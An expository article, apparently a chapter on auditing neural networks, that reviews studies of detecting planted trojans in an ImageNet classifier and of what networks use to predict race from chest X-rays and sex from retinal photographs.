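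The best hope of detecting an unnamed shortcut is that shortcuts leave similar traces, so that a classifier trained on squares and stripes would also flag a model that relies on a hospital tag. The researchers trained and tested each classifier on a single signal, so their scores don't measure whether detection transfers between signals. They report that the scores hold up under other network architectures and training procedures, which is a different kind of robustness.

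Even a classifier that did transfer would raise many false alarms. The experiments used equal numbers of shortcut and clean models. Suppose instead that only 10 of every 100 hospital models rely on a shortcut, and that the classifier correctly classifies 80% of each kind. It flags 8 of the 10 shortcut models and 18 of the 90 clean ones, so about 70% of its warnings are wrong. A warning also doesn't identify the shortcut, so someone would still have to find it. The score is more useful to developers of explanation methods who want to know which methods carry any information.

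### Twelve triggers in one network

A larger test with planted faults kept people in it. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, worked with trojans, which are faults that somebody plants in a network so that a trigger in the input produces a wrong output. They planted twelve in a ResNet-50 that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, by training it further on data that included some altered images. There were four triggers of each of three kinds:

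- A patch is a small picture pasted into the photograph. A smiley face, for instance, makes the network answer "bullfrog".
- A style trigger changes the look of the whole image, for example to the texture of elephant skin or wood grain.
- A natural trigger is an ordinary object that is already in the scene. A fork makes the network answer "cicada".

The patches worked in 92% to 98% of new images, the styles in 82% to 100%, and the natural objects in 31% to 43%. The network's accuracy on normal images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

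Like a hospital tag, these triggers predict a label in the training data, but they are much rarer. Only about one training image in 3,000 had a given patch or style, and a person checking the finished network would normally have no images with the trigger. Feature attribution can't help without such images. Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on images that did contain the patch and measured how well each heatmap matched the patch's location. Only occlusion consistently beat an edge detector, which marks outlines without using the network. Occlusion covers one part of the image at a time and records how the output changes.

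Feature synthesis doesn't need such images because it builds new ones that push the network towards a chosen class, in the hope that they will resemble the trigger. Casper and colleagues compared seven existing methods and two of their own. TABOR searches for a compact trigger, penalising large or scattered ones. Feature visualisation, which they tested in four versions, optimises an image to excite a neuron, and adversarial patches optimise the pixels of a pasted square. Robust feature-level adversaries adjust an image generator instead, so the patches look more like real things. Their SNAFUE method starts from such patches and searches 265,457 real images for ones that the network represents similarly.

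For each method, 100 people looked at ten images per trigger and tried to pick the trigger. The table gives the percentage who were right. The averages for each kind of trigger are calculated from the results Casper and colleagues published for individual triggers.

| Method | Patches | Styles | Natural objects | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Best feature visualisation | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
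| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| Robust feature-level adversaries | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| The same, with a retrained generator | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine methods together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

Participants chose from eight options, one of which was always the trigger, so chance is 12.5%. An engineer has no predefined list that contains the right answer, so the 49% measures how often people can recognise a trigger once somebody has named it for them. The list also distorts the scores. TABOR has the best result for styles, but its images looked essentially like random noise. Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise happened to resemble the correct option more than the others, and that participants picked that option because they had to choose something.

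The methods also failed unpredictably. With robust feature-level adversaries, 98% of people identified the fork, but with the retrained generator only 1% did. SNAFUE can't return an object that is missing from its image collection. When Casper and colleagues added the actual patches to the collection, SNAFUE ranked the right one in its top ten for only two of the four patches.

### Four secret triggers

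The network also contained four triggers that the researchers kept secret. A competition at the 2024 conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) had two challenges, finding these triggers and beating the 49%. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report that Yun's team beat the 49% with a modified version of the retrained generator.

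The secret triggers are better evidence about discovery, because entrants had no list of answers to choose from. The rules in MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* allowed each entrant one guess per trigger, using any method. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries found all four, two found three, and one found only the spoon, for a total of 15 correct guesses out of 20.

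However, entrants knew that the network had exactly four more triggers, that all were natural objects, and which wrong answer each one produced. An engineer doesn't know whether her model has a shortcut at all. Both entries that found every trigger also compared the faulty network with a clean one. Clean ImageNet networks are free to download, but most medical models have no clean version to compare against.

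One of those entries used a concept test, *TextCAVs* (2024), which replaces the example images in TCAV with words. It uses CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space, and a trained linear layer that converts CLIP's representation of a word into a direction in the tested network's activations. An analyst can therefore test a new concept by typing its name. For the competition, Angus Nicolson had a language model list words similar to each ImageNet class, then ranked them by how much more sensitive the faulty network was to them than a clean network was. The concept set was finite, but it was long enough to include carrots and chairs even though no one had suspected them. This is encouraging for concept tests, at least for shortcuts that have ordinary names.

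Carnegie Mellon University's *SaTML CNN Interpretability Competition Submission* (2024), which took second place in the main challenge, failed to identify style triggers when it had to write captions without options to choose from. It described the fork and the donuts correctly. For the jaguar style, which made the network answer with a breed of dog, the caption described a dog standing in the grass with a toy. For wood grain, it described birds on a branch. Casper and colleagues conclude that either current tools can't interpret style triggers or the triggers are too hard for people to recognise. TCAV had the same trouble with a planted blur in the hidden-tag study, so changes spread over the whole image may be a general weak point.

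### How far planted faults can be trusted

A study with planted faults can measure a detection rate, the share of similar faults that a tool or person finds, but it needs many faults to do so. A tool that finds half of all natural triggers would still find four out of four about one time in sixteen. Other researchers have since planted dependencies in 130 vision models. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues built more than 720 language models that follow known decision rules, and found that gradient-based methods beat tests that use only a model's inputs and outputs, while other interpretability methods struggled. Larger numbers make the detection rate more precise, but the rate still covers only planted rules.

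The planted faults are also not a fair sample of real ones. Casper and colleagues chose triggers that the general public would easily recognise because they wanted to test tools meant for people. They add that trojans tend to be strongly learned, so finding them may be much easier than real debugging. The planted signals in the hidden-tag study had the same limit. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* calls the benchmark a "basic sanity check" and says that real faults need not look like trojans.

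A tool's detection rate on planted shortcuts isn't enough to estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose a tool finds 9 of 12 planted shortcuts and 3 that nobody planted. If real shortcuts are as easy to find as planted ones, those 3 are about 75% of the real ones, and only one remains. If the tool finds just 10% of real shortcuts, there are about 30, and 27 remain. To know which estimate is closer, the researchers would need a complete list of the model's real shortcuts.

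## Predicting race from medical images: a search for the signal

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya and colleagues trained networks that could tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Unlike researchers who plant a trigger, they didn't know what the networks used. They spent much of the study listing and testing the explanations they could think of, but didn't find the answer.

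### What the networks could predict

Race here means the race patients reported for themselves. Gichoya and colleagues define it as a social, political and legal category that depends on how people identify and how others see them, and they note that genetic variation is greater within races than between them. They studied Asian, Black and White patients but excluded Hispanic patients, because the hospitals recorded them inconsistently, and groups with too few patients, such as Native Americans.

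Most of the images came from three collections of chest X-rays, which were MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, CheXpert from Stanford, and a private one from Emory University. Each covers 53,073 to 90,518 patients. The researchers also used smaller sets of chest CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of the hand and neck. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case (say, a Black patient) above a random negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.0.

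| Images | Tested on the same collection | Tested on a different collection |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.91 to 0.98 |
| Chest CT | 0.96 | 0.87 and 0.90 |
| Neck X-ray | 0.91 | not tested |
| Hand X-ray | 0.87 | not tested |
| Mammogram | 0.81 | not tested |

The ranges in the article's abstract, 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays and 0.87 to 0.96 for CT, combine both columns. The right-hand column is more impressive, because a network that had learned one hospital's practices should do badly at others.

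Jabbour and colleagues had earlier reached only 0.66 on 1,296 chest X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues suspect the score was low because of how that team reused a network trained on other collections, but they couldn't check without access to the data.

They also didn't measure how well radiologists do. For *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, three radiologists with more than ten years' experience in chest imaging labelled the race, sex and age of patients on 480 X-rays. The paper reports that a model encoded this information beyond human level. The radiologists hadn't practised the task, though, so the comparison doesn't show whether people could learn it.

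### Testing the patient's characteristics

The simplest explanation is that race correlates with something else visible in the image, such as body weight. To test this, Gichoya and colleagues trained simple models to predict race from such a characteristic alone. If the network relied mainly on that characteristic, these models should do nearly as well as the network.

Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the networks still scored between 0.92 and 0.99 among patients of similar body-mass index. These results rule out the index itself as the main signal, but not body shape, because two people with the same index can carry their weight differently, and an X-ray shows where the tissue is.

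**Breast density.** On mammograms, density alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.54, and density with age reached 0.61, compared with 0.81 for the network. The abstract gives 0.61 for density. The gap is narrower than for chest X-rays, mostly because the network does worse on mammograms.

**Disease.** Some diseases are more common among Black patients, so a network might infer race from signs of disease. But the disease labels predicted race with an AUC of at most 0.61 in MIMIC-CXR and 0.57 in CheXpert. Among X-rays labelled "no finding", the network's AUC was between 0.91 and 0.95, about the same as for all patients. The network therefore doesn't rely mainly on what the 14 labels capture, but the labels don't record severity and omit many conditions.

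One result fits the disease explanation better. When the researchers trained a network on MIMIC-CXR data with an equal distribution of diseases, the AUC was only 0.75. The article lists this number but doesn't discuss it in the main text. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, so a smaller training set may account for some of the drop from 0.97. But the drop is large, and the disease labels alone don't explain it.

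The networks recognised race about equally well in men and women and in every age group. The researchers were looking for the effects of discrimination and environmental stress, which should build up over a lifetime and make race easier to predict in older patients. The result is evidence against a signal that grows with age, but harm done early in life could have effects that stay constant.

Three types of model that combined age, sex, disease and body size reached 0.64 or 0.65, while the image networks exceeded 0.95. This is the strongest result in the group because it answers the objection that several weak clues might add up, though only for these clues as they appear in the medical records.

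### Altering the images

The researchers then changed the images themselves. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, describes these experiments in more detail.

Black patients have a higher average bone density, and bone appears bright on an X-ray. To test whether the networks relied on this difference, the team clipped brightness above 60% of the maximum. The networks still reached an AUC of 0.96 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.94 on CheXpert for Black patients. The researchers acknowledge that some bone may have remained visible, so the experiment shows only that the networks did not need the brightest pixel values.

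Next they filtered the images by spatial frequency. A low-pass filter keeps broad shapes and removes fine detail, and a high-pass filter does the reverse. Networks trained on low-pass images predicted race well until the images were badly blurred, and networks trained on high-pass images did so even when the radiologists on the team could no longer recognize the images as X-rays. So neither the broad shapes nor the fine detail is necessary for the prediction.

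The signal was not confined to one part of the image either. When the researchers divided each X-ray into nine squares, blanked one out and retrained, the AUC stayed at 0.90 or 0.91 whichever square was missing. They also trained networks on one square at a time. The 2022 article describes the results as almost identical to whole-image results in most cases, but the 2021 figures vary more. The squares in the top row gave AUCs of 0.87 or 0.88, the middle row 0.81 or 0.82, and the bottom row 0.75, 0.60 and 0.75. The top of the image seems to carry more information about race than the bottom.

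The researchers used two designs in these experiments. For the nine squares and the filters, they trained new networks on the altered images. A new network can learn to use whatever remains, so a high score shows that the missing part isn't necessary for predicting race, but not that the original network ignored it. For noise, blur and the regions marked by heatmaps, they altered only the test images. Scores fell to between 0.74 and 0.80 with noise, and between 0.64 and 0.72 with blur. A network may do badly on such images because it has never seen any like them, so these drops don't show that the noise or blur removed the race signal.

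The last candidate was the equipment. Networks trained on images from a single machine or a single hospital location still predicted race well, so they can't have relied on recognising the machine. But this result doesn't rule out differences in how staff take the images, such as the exposure, the patient's position, and whether they bring a portable machine to the bed.

Banerjee and colleagues wrote that all patients in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert went through the same locations and processes, independent of race. The 2022 article adds the word "presumably". That caution is justified, because patients at the MIMIC-CXR hospital did not all have their X-rays taken in the same way. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60.5% of the frontal X-rays in the MIMIC-CXR data it used came from portable machines.

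### Why eliminating candidates one by one isn't enough

A network can combine many clues that are each nearly useless. Suppose that each clue is a measurement that follows a bell curve with the same spread in two groups of patients, and that the groups' averages are $d$ standard deviations apart. With $n$ independent clues of equal quality, the best combination gives

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

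where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A clue with an AUC of 0.60 has a $d$ of about 0.36. Fifty-five such clues together give 0.97, which is about what the networks achieved. Real clues overlap, so more would be necessary, but an X-ray has room for a lot of them. An auditor who tested all 55 separately would reject each one as too weak.

Gichoya and colleagues accept that a combination of features could be part of the explanation. They tested patient characteristics in combination, but did not do the same for technical characteristics such as exposure, position and image processing.

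Their tests on other collections have a similar gap. These rule out habits specific to one hospital, but all three large chest X-ray collections are American. If hospitals across the country tended to take X-rays differently for different groups of patients, a model trained on X-rays from Boston could still use that difference to predict race from X-rays taken at Stanford.

### The case for ordinary causes

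A few months after the X-ray study, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, tried the same kind of prediction on heart ultrasound videos, 433,469 from Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles and 99,909 from Stanford. Networks trained at Stanford predicted sex with an AUC of 0.93 there and 0.85 at Cedars-Sinai. Race was much harder to predict, with AUCs of 0.71 to 0.74 at Stanford and 0.63 to 0.71 at Cedars-Sinai. Networks trained at Cedars-Sinai on the standard view reached only 0.54 to 0.60.

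Duffy and colleagues then built training sets that deliberately linked race and sex. In a balanced set, half the patients in each group were men. In an 80% set, 80% of the White patients were men and 80% of the others were women. At 100%, every White patient was a man and every other patient a woman. As they strengthened the link, the AUC for race rose towards 0.84, the AUC for predicting sex. Linking race to age instead raised it towards 0.85, the AUC for predicting age. Across all these training sets, the AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85. When they trained networks to predict sex or age on sets linked to race, the AUC hardly changed, so race added little or nothing that the networks could use.

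The experiment demonstrates that a network can appear to detect race while detecting something else. It doesn't establish that this happens to the same extent in ordinary data. At Cedars-Sinai, 58.5% of White patients and 54.1% of Black patients were men, so a classifier given only each patient's sex would separate the two groups with an AUC of about 0.52. Duffy and colleagues expect many such differences to act together, and found that recorded illnesses alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.62, comparable to the AUCs of their video networks.

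That fits the ultrasound results well but the X-ray results much less so, because predictions from medical records didn't exceed 0.65 there, while the networks exceeded 0.95. Duffy and colleagues say they can't extend their findings to other types of image. Their videos were also only 112 by 112 pixels, and a heart ultrasound shows much less of the body than a chest X-ray.

One suspected source of the race signal in chest X-rays is how staff take and process the image. In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (*Nature Communications*), Lotter (2024) argues that these technical choices affect race predictions and that correcting for them makes disease models less likely to miss illness in some groups. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite Lotter's work as evidence that technical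 factors such as the view (the direction from which the X-ray passes through the patient) contribute heavily to race prediction, and they dropped all side views from their own data for that reason. Technical factors could contribute heavily and still leave much of the signal unexplained, so the important measurement is how well a network predicts race after researchers have matched patients on every technical setting.

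Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, asked whether race could be predicted from counts of how many pixels have each shade of grey. Sutariya and Petersen report that these counts were enough to identify race. The counts contain no shapes, since shuffling the pixels would leave them unchanged, so the finding points away from anatomy, but only weakly. The shades in an X-ray depend on how much bone, fat and air the beam passes through as well as on the exposure and the software, so the cause could be technical or bodily.

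*RadDiff* (2026) goes further and concludes that race prediction from medical images relies largely on non-biological factors. Its researchers used a system that describes in words how two sets of X-rays differ to compare images of White and Asian patients. They also trained a network on 15,000 X-rays, 5,000 from each of three racial groups. Such descriptions can suggest candidate signals that nobody had listed, but they are weaker as evidence of a cause. Two sets of images can differ in ways that a network doesn't use, and a system that describes differences in words will tend to miss anything that has no name.

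### Three positions and what would separate them

On one view, the signal is in the body. This could be true without race being a biological category, since diet, work, pollution and poor medical care affect bodies and differ between groups that society treats differently. Duffy and colleagues make a similar point about illness, and warn against the false message that race reflects distinct biological features. The signal persists across hospitals, machines and parts of the image, which supports the view that it is in the body.

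Another view is that the signal comes from how hospitals take the images. Lotter's findings support this, as does the fact that nobody has found an anatomical feature that explains the signal.

The most plausible position is that both causes contribute, since there is some evidence for each and a network can use both. But almost any result is compatible with a mixture of unknown proportions, so this position is informative only if it comes with an estimate of how much each cause contributes.

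Researchers could get such an estimate in several ways:

- They could predict race from the technical records alone (view, exposure, machine, software version), as Gichoya and colleagues did with body-mass index. A score near 0.97 would settle much of the dispute, while a score near 0.6 would leave it open, for the reasons above.
- They could match patients on all those settings and train again. Any signal that remains would have to come from the body or from a setting that nobody recorded.
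- They could compare several X-rays of the same person, taken in different positions and on different machines. If the predicted race changes with the setting, the cause is technical. If it stays with the person, the cause is bodily.
- They could work with the detector's raw data. Gichoya and colleagues suggest separating the signals before the software reconstructs the image.
- They could test American networks in countries where hospitals work differently and where racial categories have a different history.

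Researchers can instead use an image generator to alter an X-ray until the predicted race changes, then look at how the altered image differs from the original. Like a concept test for race, all these experiments need records of each patient's race. Networks can also predict age, sex and smoking status from photographs of the retina, which researchers discovered only because they had records of those traits.

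### Whether disease models use race

The networks discussed so far were trained to predict race. Hospitals use networks trained to detect disease, and the danger is that these also learn to recognize race. To test this, Banerjee and colleagues in 2021 trained a network to detect disease on MIMIC-CXR, froze it, and replaced its last layer with a new one trained to predict race. The new layer reached 0.80 for Asian patients, 0.86 for Black patients and 0.84 for White patients. They concluded that disease models are likely to learn cues related to race and to use them in their decisions.

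Glocker and colleagues ran the same test with controls and found that it can't support that conclusion. On CheXpert, a disease network gave AUCs of 0.78 to 0.80 for predicting race. A network trained only on ImageNet, and not on X-rays, gave 0.77 to 0.79, and a network with random weights gave 0.67 to 0.75. The test measures how much race information a new layer can extract from almost any reasonable transformation of the image, so it reveals very little about what the disease network learned and nothing about what information that network uses.

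Glocker and colleagues then trained one network to predict disease, sex and race together. Its AUC for race was about 0.17 higher than the disease network's, so a disease network keeps far less race information than it could. The new network detected disease equally well, which suggests that knowing race doesn't help with the task. Along the main directions of variation inside the ordinary disease network, they saw no obvious separation by race in the direction for disease, although younger patients did cluster with the healthy ones. Using statistical tests, they still found some association between race and the network's output for pleural effusion. They found no strong evidence that the network uses race, but warn that their methods could miss a weak effect.

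### The underdiagnosis gap

Disease models do make different errors for different groups. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained networks on three large collections and measured how often each one declared a sick patient healthy. Let $Y = 1$ mean that the X-ray's true label is "no finding", and $\hat{Y} = 1$ that the network predicts "no finding". The underdiagnosis rate for a group $s$ is

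$$\text{FPR}_s = P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid s, Y = 0)$$

In MIMIC-CXR, the only collection for which they had patients' race, the rate was higher for Black and Hispanic patients than for White patients. It was also higher for women, people under 20, and patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes.

Glocker and colleagues measured the same rate, using a threshold at which it was 0.20 across all patients. They then drew new test sets from the same X-rays so that the racial groups were equal in size and had similar ages and disease rates.

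| Test set | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, original | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| MIMIC-CXR, resampled | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| CheXpert, original | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| CheXpert, resampled | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In the original MIMIC-CXR data, the network classifies 250 of every 1,000 sick Black patients as healthy, compared with 190 of every 1,000 sick White patients. Most of the gap disappears after resampling. Age is a likely reason, since Black patients in these collections were several years younger on average and the network tends to treat younger patients as healthier. When tested on MIMIC-CXR, a network trained on CheXpert missed the same share of sick White patients and of sick Black patients as one trained on MIMIC-CXR, and a similar share of sick Asian patients (0.19 against 0.17). This also suggests that the gap comes from who is in the test set.

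This is good evidence against one explanation of the gap, that the network recognises Black patients and assesses them differently. But a hospital treats the people who come to it, not a resampled population, so the 250 patients would still go home without treatment. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that equal rates are desirable even when disease is more common in one group. They also point out that the labels come from clinical records, which may reflect underdiagnosis by doctors. Resampling can't correct a wrong label, as Glocker and colleagues acknowledge, and the two collections could share the same bias.

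Resampling also left some differences in place: on CheXpert, the network still found 78% of pleural effusions in White patients and 72% in Black patients. Such differences may be larger in foundation models, which developers train on very large collections and then adapt to many tasks. Sutariya and Petersen report that the same group studied one in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* and found more pronounced differences between races in its internal features than in those of an ordinary disease network.

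### Removing the signal

If race information inside a disease network causes the gap, removing it should narrow the gap. Sutariya and Petersen tried removing it before training. They used one frontal X-ray per patient from MIMIC-CXR, trained disease networks on differently prepared images, and tested them on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. Masking blanks out everything except the lungs and a margin around them. Cropping keeps only a rectangle that contains the lungs. CLAHE evens out contrast in small tiles. The table gives AUCs, and the last column is the average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups.

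| Method | Race, MIMIC-CXR | Race, CheXpert | Diagnosis, CheXpert | Gap between races, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| CLAHE | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

They recommend cropping, which lowered the race score on CheXpert and left diagnosis almost unchanged. The benefit is small and doesn't appear on MIMIC-CXR. Their race scores come from the frozen-network test, so they measure encoding. The gap in the last column is more relevant to reliance, and it doesn't follow the race scores. Masking removed the most race information but didn't change the gap, while the gap was slightly smaller after CLAHE, which removed none. Four methods are too few to establish a pattern, but these results give no reason to expect that less encoding means fairer diagnosis.

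All four race scores on MIMIC-CXR are much lower than the 0.80 to 0.86 that Banerjee and colleagues found in 2021. Sutariya and Petersen had already taken several precautions before applying any of the three methods, including dropping side views and randomly varying the training images. Their test also included Hispanic patients and used different proportions of each group, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from better control of technical factors.

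*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) reaches a different conclusion, arguing that disease networks perform unequally across groups because they encode age, race and sex. The researchers trained networks on images of the chest, retina and skin, and all of them encoded these attributes. According to an MIT news story that Everyday AI republished, the models that predicted demographics most accurately also had the biggest performance gaps. A third factor could produce this correlation across models. For instance, a model that learns more detail of every kind might become better both at predicting race and at exploiting differences in how common a disease is.

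Kim and colleagues (2026) instead altered the internal features of six foundation models. They subtracted the part from which a linear model could predict a given patient attribute, then retrained the disease classifier on the rest. The features predicted whether a patient was Black or White with an average AUC of 0.83, but subtracting race lowered the AUC for disease by only 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to predict from the features, with an AUC of 0.77, but subtracting it lowered the AUC for disease by 0.018, twelve times as much. The attributes whose removal noticeably hurt disease classification were those with a strong statistical link to the disease.

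In the same study, the gap in diagnostic AUC between racial groups averaged 0.069 across nine models, and it wasn't larger in the models that depended more on race. Subtracting race together with the heart conditions correlated with it didn't narrow the gap. Kim and colleagues found that the gap was related to how common each condition is in each group.

Their method removes only what a linear model can find. A small neural network could still predict race from the features afterward with an AUC of 0.91, so a disease model that used race nonlinearly could have passed the test. They repeated the experiment on five attributes with a method that also removes nonlinear information. Race and sex again mattered least, about a fifth as much as heart failure, but removing them still had some effect.

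## Predicting sex and age from photographs of the retina

Networks can also predict sex and age from photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. As with race in X-rays, nobody knew at first what the networks were using. For sex, though, researchers have got further in explaining the predictions using features that a person can measure.

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients. Most of the patients came from EyePACS, an American service that screens for diabetic eye disease, and the rest from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97. They predicted the age of UK Biobank participants with an average error of 3.26 years, compared with 7.06 years from guessing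 the average age for everyone. Eye doctors knew of no visible difference between men and women in such photographs.

The researchers used heatmaps to look for the source of the signal, and three ophthalmologists examined them without knowing what each one was meant to explain. For age, 95% of the heatmaps highlighted the blood vessels. For sex, 78% highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and 71% the vessels. But the heatmaps came from smaller networks trained separately from those that scored 0.97. They also don't show whether the disc's size, colour, edge or crossing vessels matter.

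### Discovery or shortcut

The label is sex, so a shortcut would be something that reveals a person's sex without being part of the eye. *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) lists explanations that ophthalmologists had suggested, from the distance between the optic disc and the fovea (the spot of sharpest vision) to traces of mascara.

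It is reasonable to call such a signal a discovery about the eye if it meets four conditions:

- It survives outside data, so a network trained in one place also works on photographs from another.
- People can measure it without the model.
- It has a plausible cause.
- It remains when researchers control for the camera and the site.

A shortcut could meet some of these conditions. Mascara, for instance, could help a network in many countries and with any camera.

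### Outside data

Dieck and colleagues complained in 2020 that nobody had replicated the Google team's AUC of 0.97 for predicting sex, and that the team had neither shared its model nor explained it in detail. They then trained their own network on UK Biobank photographs and reached 82.9% accuracy, which they count as a replication. That is weaker than the original. *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors* (Gerrits, Elen and colleagues, 2020) reports an AUC of 0.97 and an accuracy of 93% for a network trained on photographs of 3,000 people in Qatar. The average error for age was 2.78 years.

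*Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) used a Google platform that builds a network without any coding. Its abstract gives 84,743 as the number of UK Biobank photographs used for training, but its table shows that this is the number of patients, who supplied 173,819 photographs. The network predicted sex with an AUC of 0.93. *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning* (Betzler, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reached an AUC of 0.94 per person with photographs of 9,956 Malay, Indian and Chinese adults in Singapore.

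These results show that the photographs from each place contain a signal, but it may not be the same signal, because each team trained a new network that could have learned something local. Even the two test sets that Poplin and colleagues used came from the same sources as their training data. A better test is to run a trained network on photographs from a different source. When Korot and colleagues ran theirs on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6%.

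Most of the drop came from diseased eyes. The network predicted sex correctly in 85.4% of the photographs without disease at the fovea and 69.4% of those with it. Korot and colleagues infer that the fovea matters for predicting sex, but the network had trained mostly on healthy people and may do worse on any eye that looks unfamiliar. The result for healthy eyes is good evidence that the signal transfers, although both sets of photographs are British, and because the records are anonymous, we can't rule out that some people appear in both.

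### Measuring the difference by hand

The signal can also be measured without the network, using features that eye doctors already know how to measure. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2024), in *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters*, took 42 measurements from photographs of 1,653 healthy right eyes on the Japanese island of Kumejima. They measured the brightness of red, green and blue light at the fovea and at eight spots around the optic disc, and red's share of the total at each spot. They also measured four vessel angles, the angle from the disc to the fovea, and how oval the disc is. A regression model combined these measurements into a "fundus sex index" between 0 and 1, which averaged 0.35 for men and 0.64 for women. Women had more oval discs, vessels closer to the fovea and a greener area around the disc.

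The 42 measurements are a predefined concept set, so the index can't show what the networks use. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), instead started from a network, which they trained on 3,306 photographs. They excluded diseased eyes so that it couldn't rely on diseases more common in one sex. It performed much worse than the Google networks, with AUCs of 0.66 and 0.73 on its two test sets.

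The researchers then altered real photographs step by step to raise the network's score for "male" or "female". The "male" versions gained thick, tube-like structures resembling vessels, and their optic discs became sharper. From these images and from heatmaps, the researchers wrote down 14 hypotheses, such as "the area around the disc is darker in men". The heatmaps were made partly with Guided Backprop, which Adebayo and colleagues had found to depend little on a network's upper layers. That matters less here because the researchers used the heatmaps only to come up with hypotheses, which they then tested on photographs the network had never seen.

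Nine of the 14 differences were significant in the first 100 photographs. The researchers retested those nine on 400 more, correcting for testing several hypotheses at once, and five were significant again. The table gives each difference as a fraction of the standard deviation, which is the typical spread among people of the same sex.

| Difference in men's eyes | First 100 photographs | Next 400 photographs |
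|---|---|---|
| More points where vessels branch or end | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 |
| Darker area around the disc | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Greater total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| More vessel coverage in the upper outer quarter | 0.61 | 0.19 |

The differences shrank in the larger set, as expected when researchers keep only the hypotheses that did well in a small sample. Without it, they would have overstated the first two differences more than threefold. The last two only just passed, and the evidence for them is weaker than it looks because the test treats all 500 photographs as independent, though they came from 367 patients.

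The darker area around the disc is probably the best-supported feature. The Kumejima measurements, taken in a different population and by a different method, also show less green and blue light there in men. Dieck and colleagues found no colour difference, but they had adjusted the contrast of their photographs in a way that would hide one.

None of this shows that a network relies on these features, because Delavari and colleagues didn't test whether changing any of them, such as the brightness around the disc, changed the network's output.

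### Teaching people to do it

Delavari and colleagues also tested whether people could learn the task. In each trial, a participant saw two retinal photographs, one from a man and one from a woman, and picked the man's. Before training, 26 ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time and 31 people with no experience of such photographs were right 52.0% of the time, both close to chance. Participants then had about 15 minutes of training, a short presentation on the new features followed by 50 practice pairs with feedback. Afterwards, the ophthalmologists scored 65.9% and the others 66.2%, so the ophthalmologists' experience gave them no advantage.

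Each trial was a choice within a pair, so these scores can be compared directly with the network's AUCs of 0.66 and 0.73. People had learned to do about as well as the weak network that had led to the features.

Participants may not have relied on those features alone. If the five differences in the table were independent, combining them would give an AUC of about 0.65. Three of them describe almost the same thing, the amount of vessel network, so the real figure is probably lower. Participants may have picked up something else from the practice pairs, or their eyes may judge these features better than the software does. A comparison group that practised with feedback but without the presentation would help distinguish these possibilities.

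Dieck and colleagues had less success with an online quiz that taught people to judge the angle between two veins near the disc. The 210 participants averaged 54% correct, and the best reached around 70%. Their task was harder because they saw single photographs rather than pairs. If the evidence follows bell curves, a person who picks correctly from 66% of pairs would classify only about 61% of single photographs correctly.

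### Looking for a cause

Men's eyes are slightly longer than women's, averaging 23.71 mm against 23.28 mm on Kumejima. Eye length is related to the colour measurements, so it could explain part of the colour difference. But it doesn't fit the difference in vessel position. Yamashita and colleagues note that vessels lie closer to the fovea in longer eyes, yet they found them closer in women, whose eyes are shorter. Among people of the same sex, eye length accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the index, and body height for almost none.

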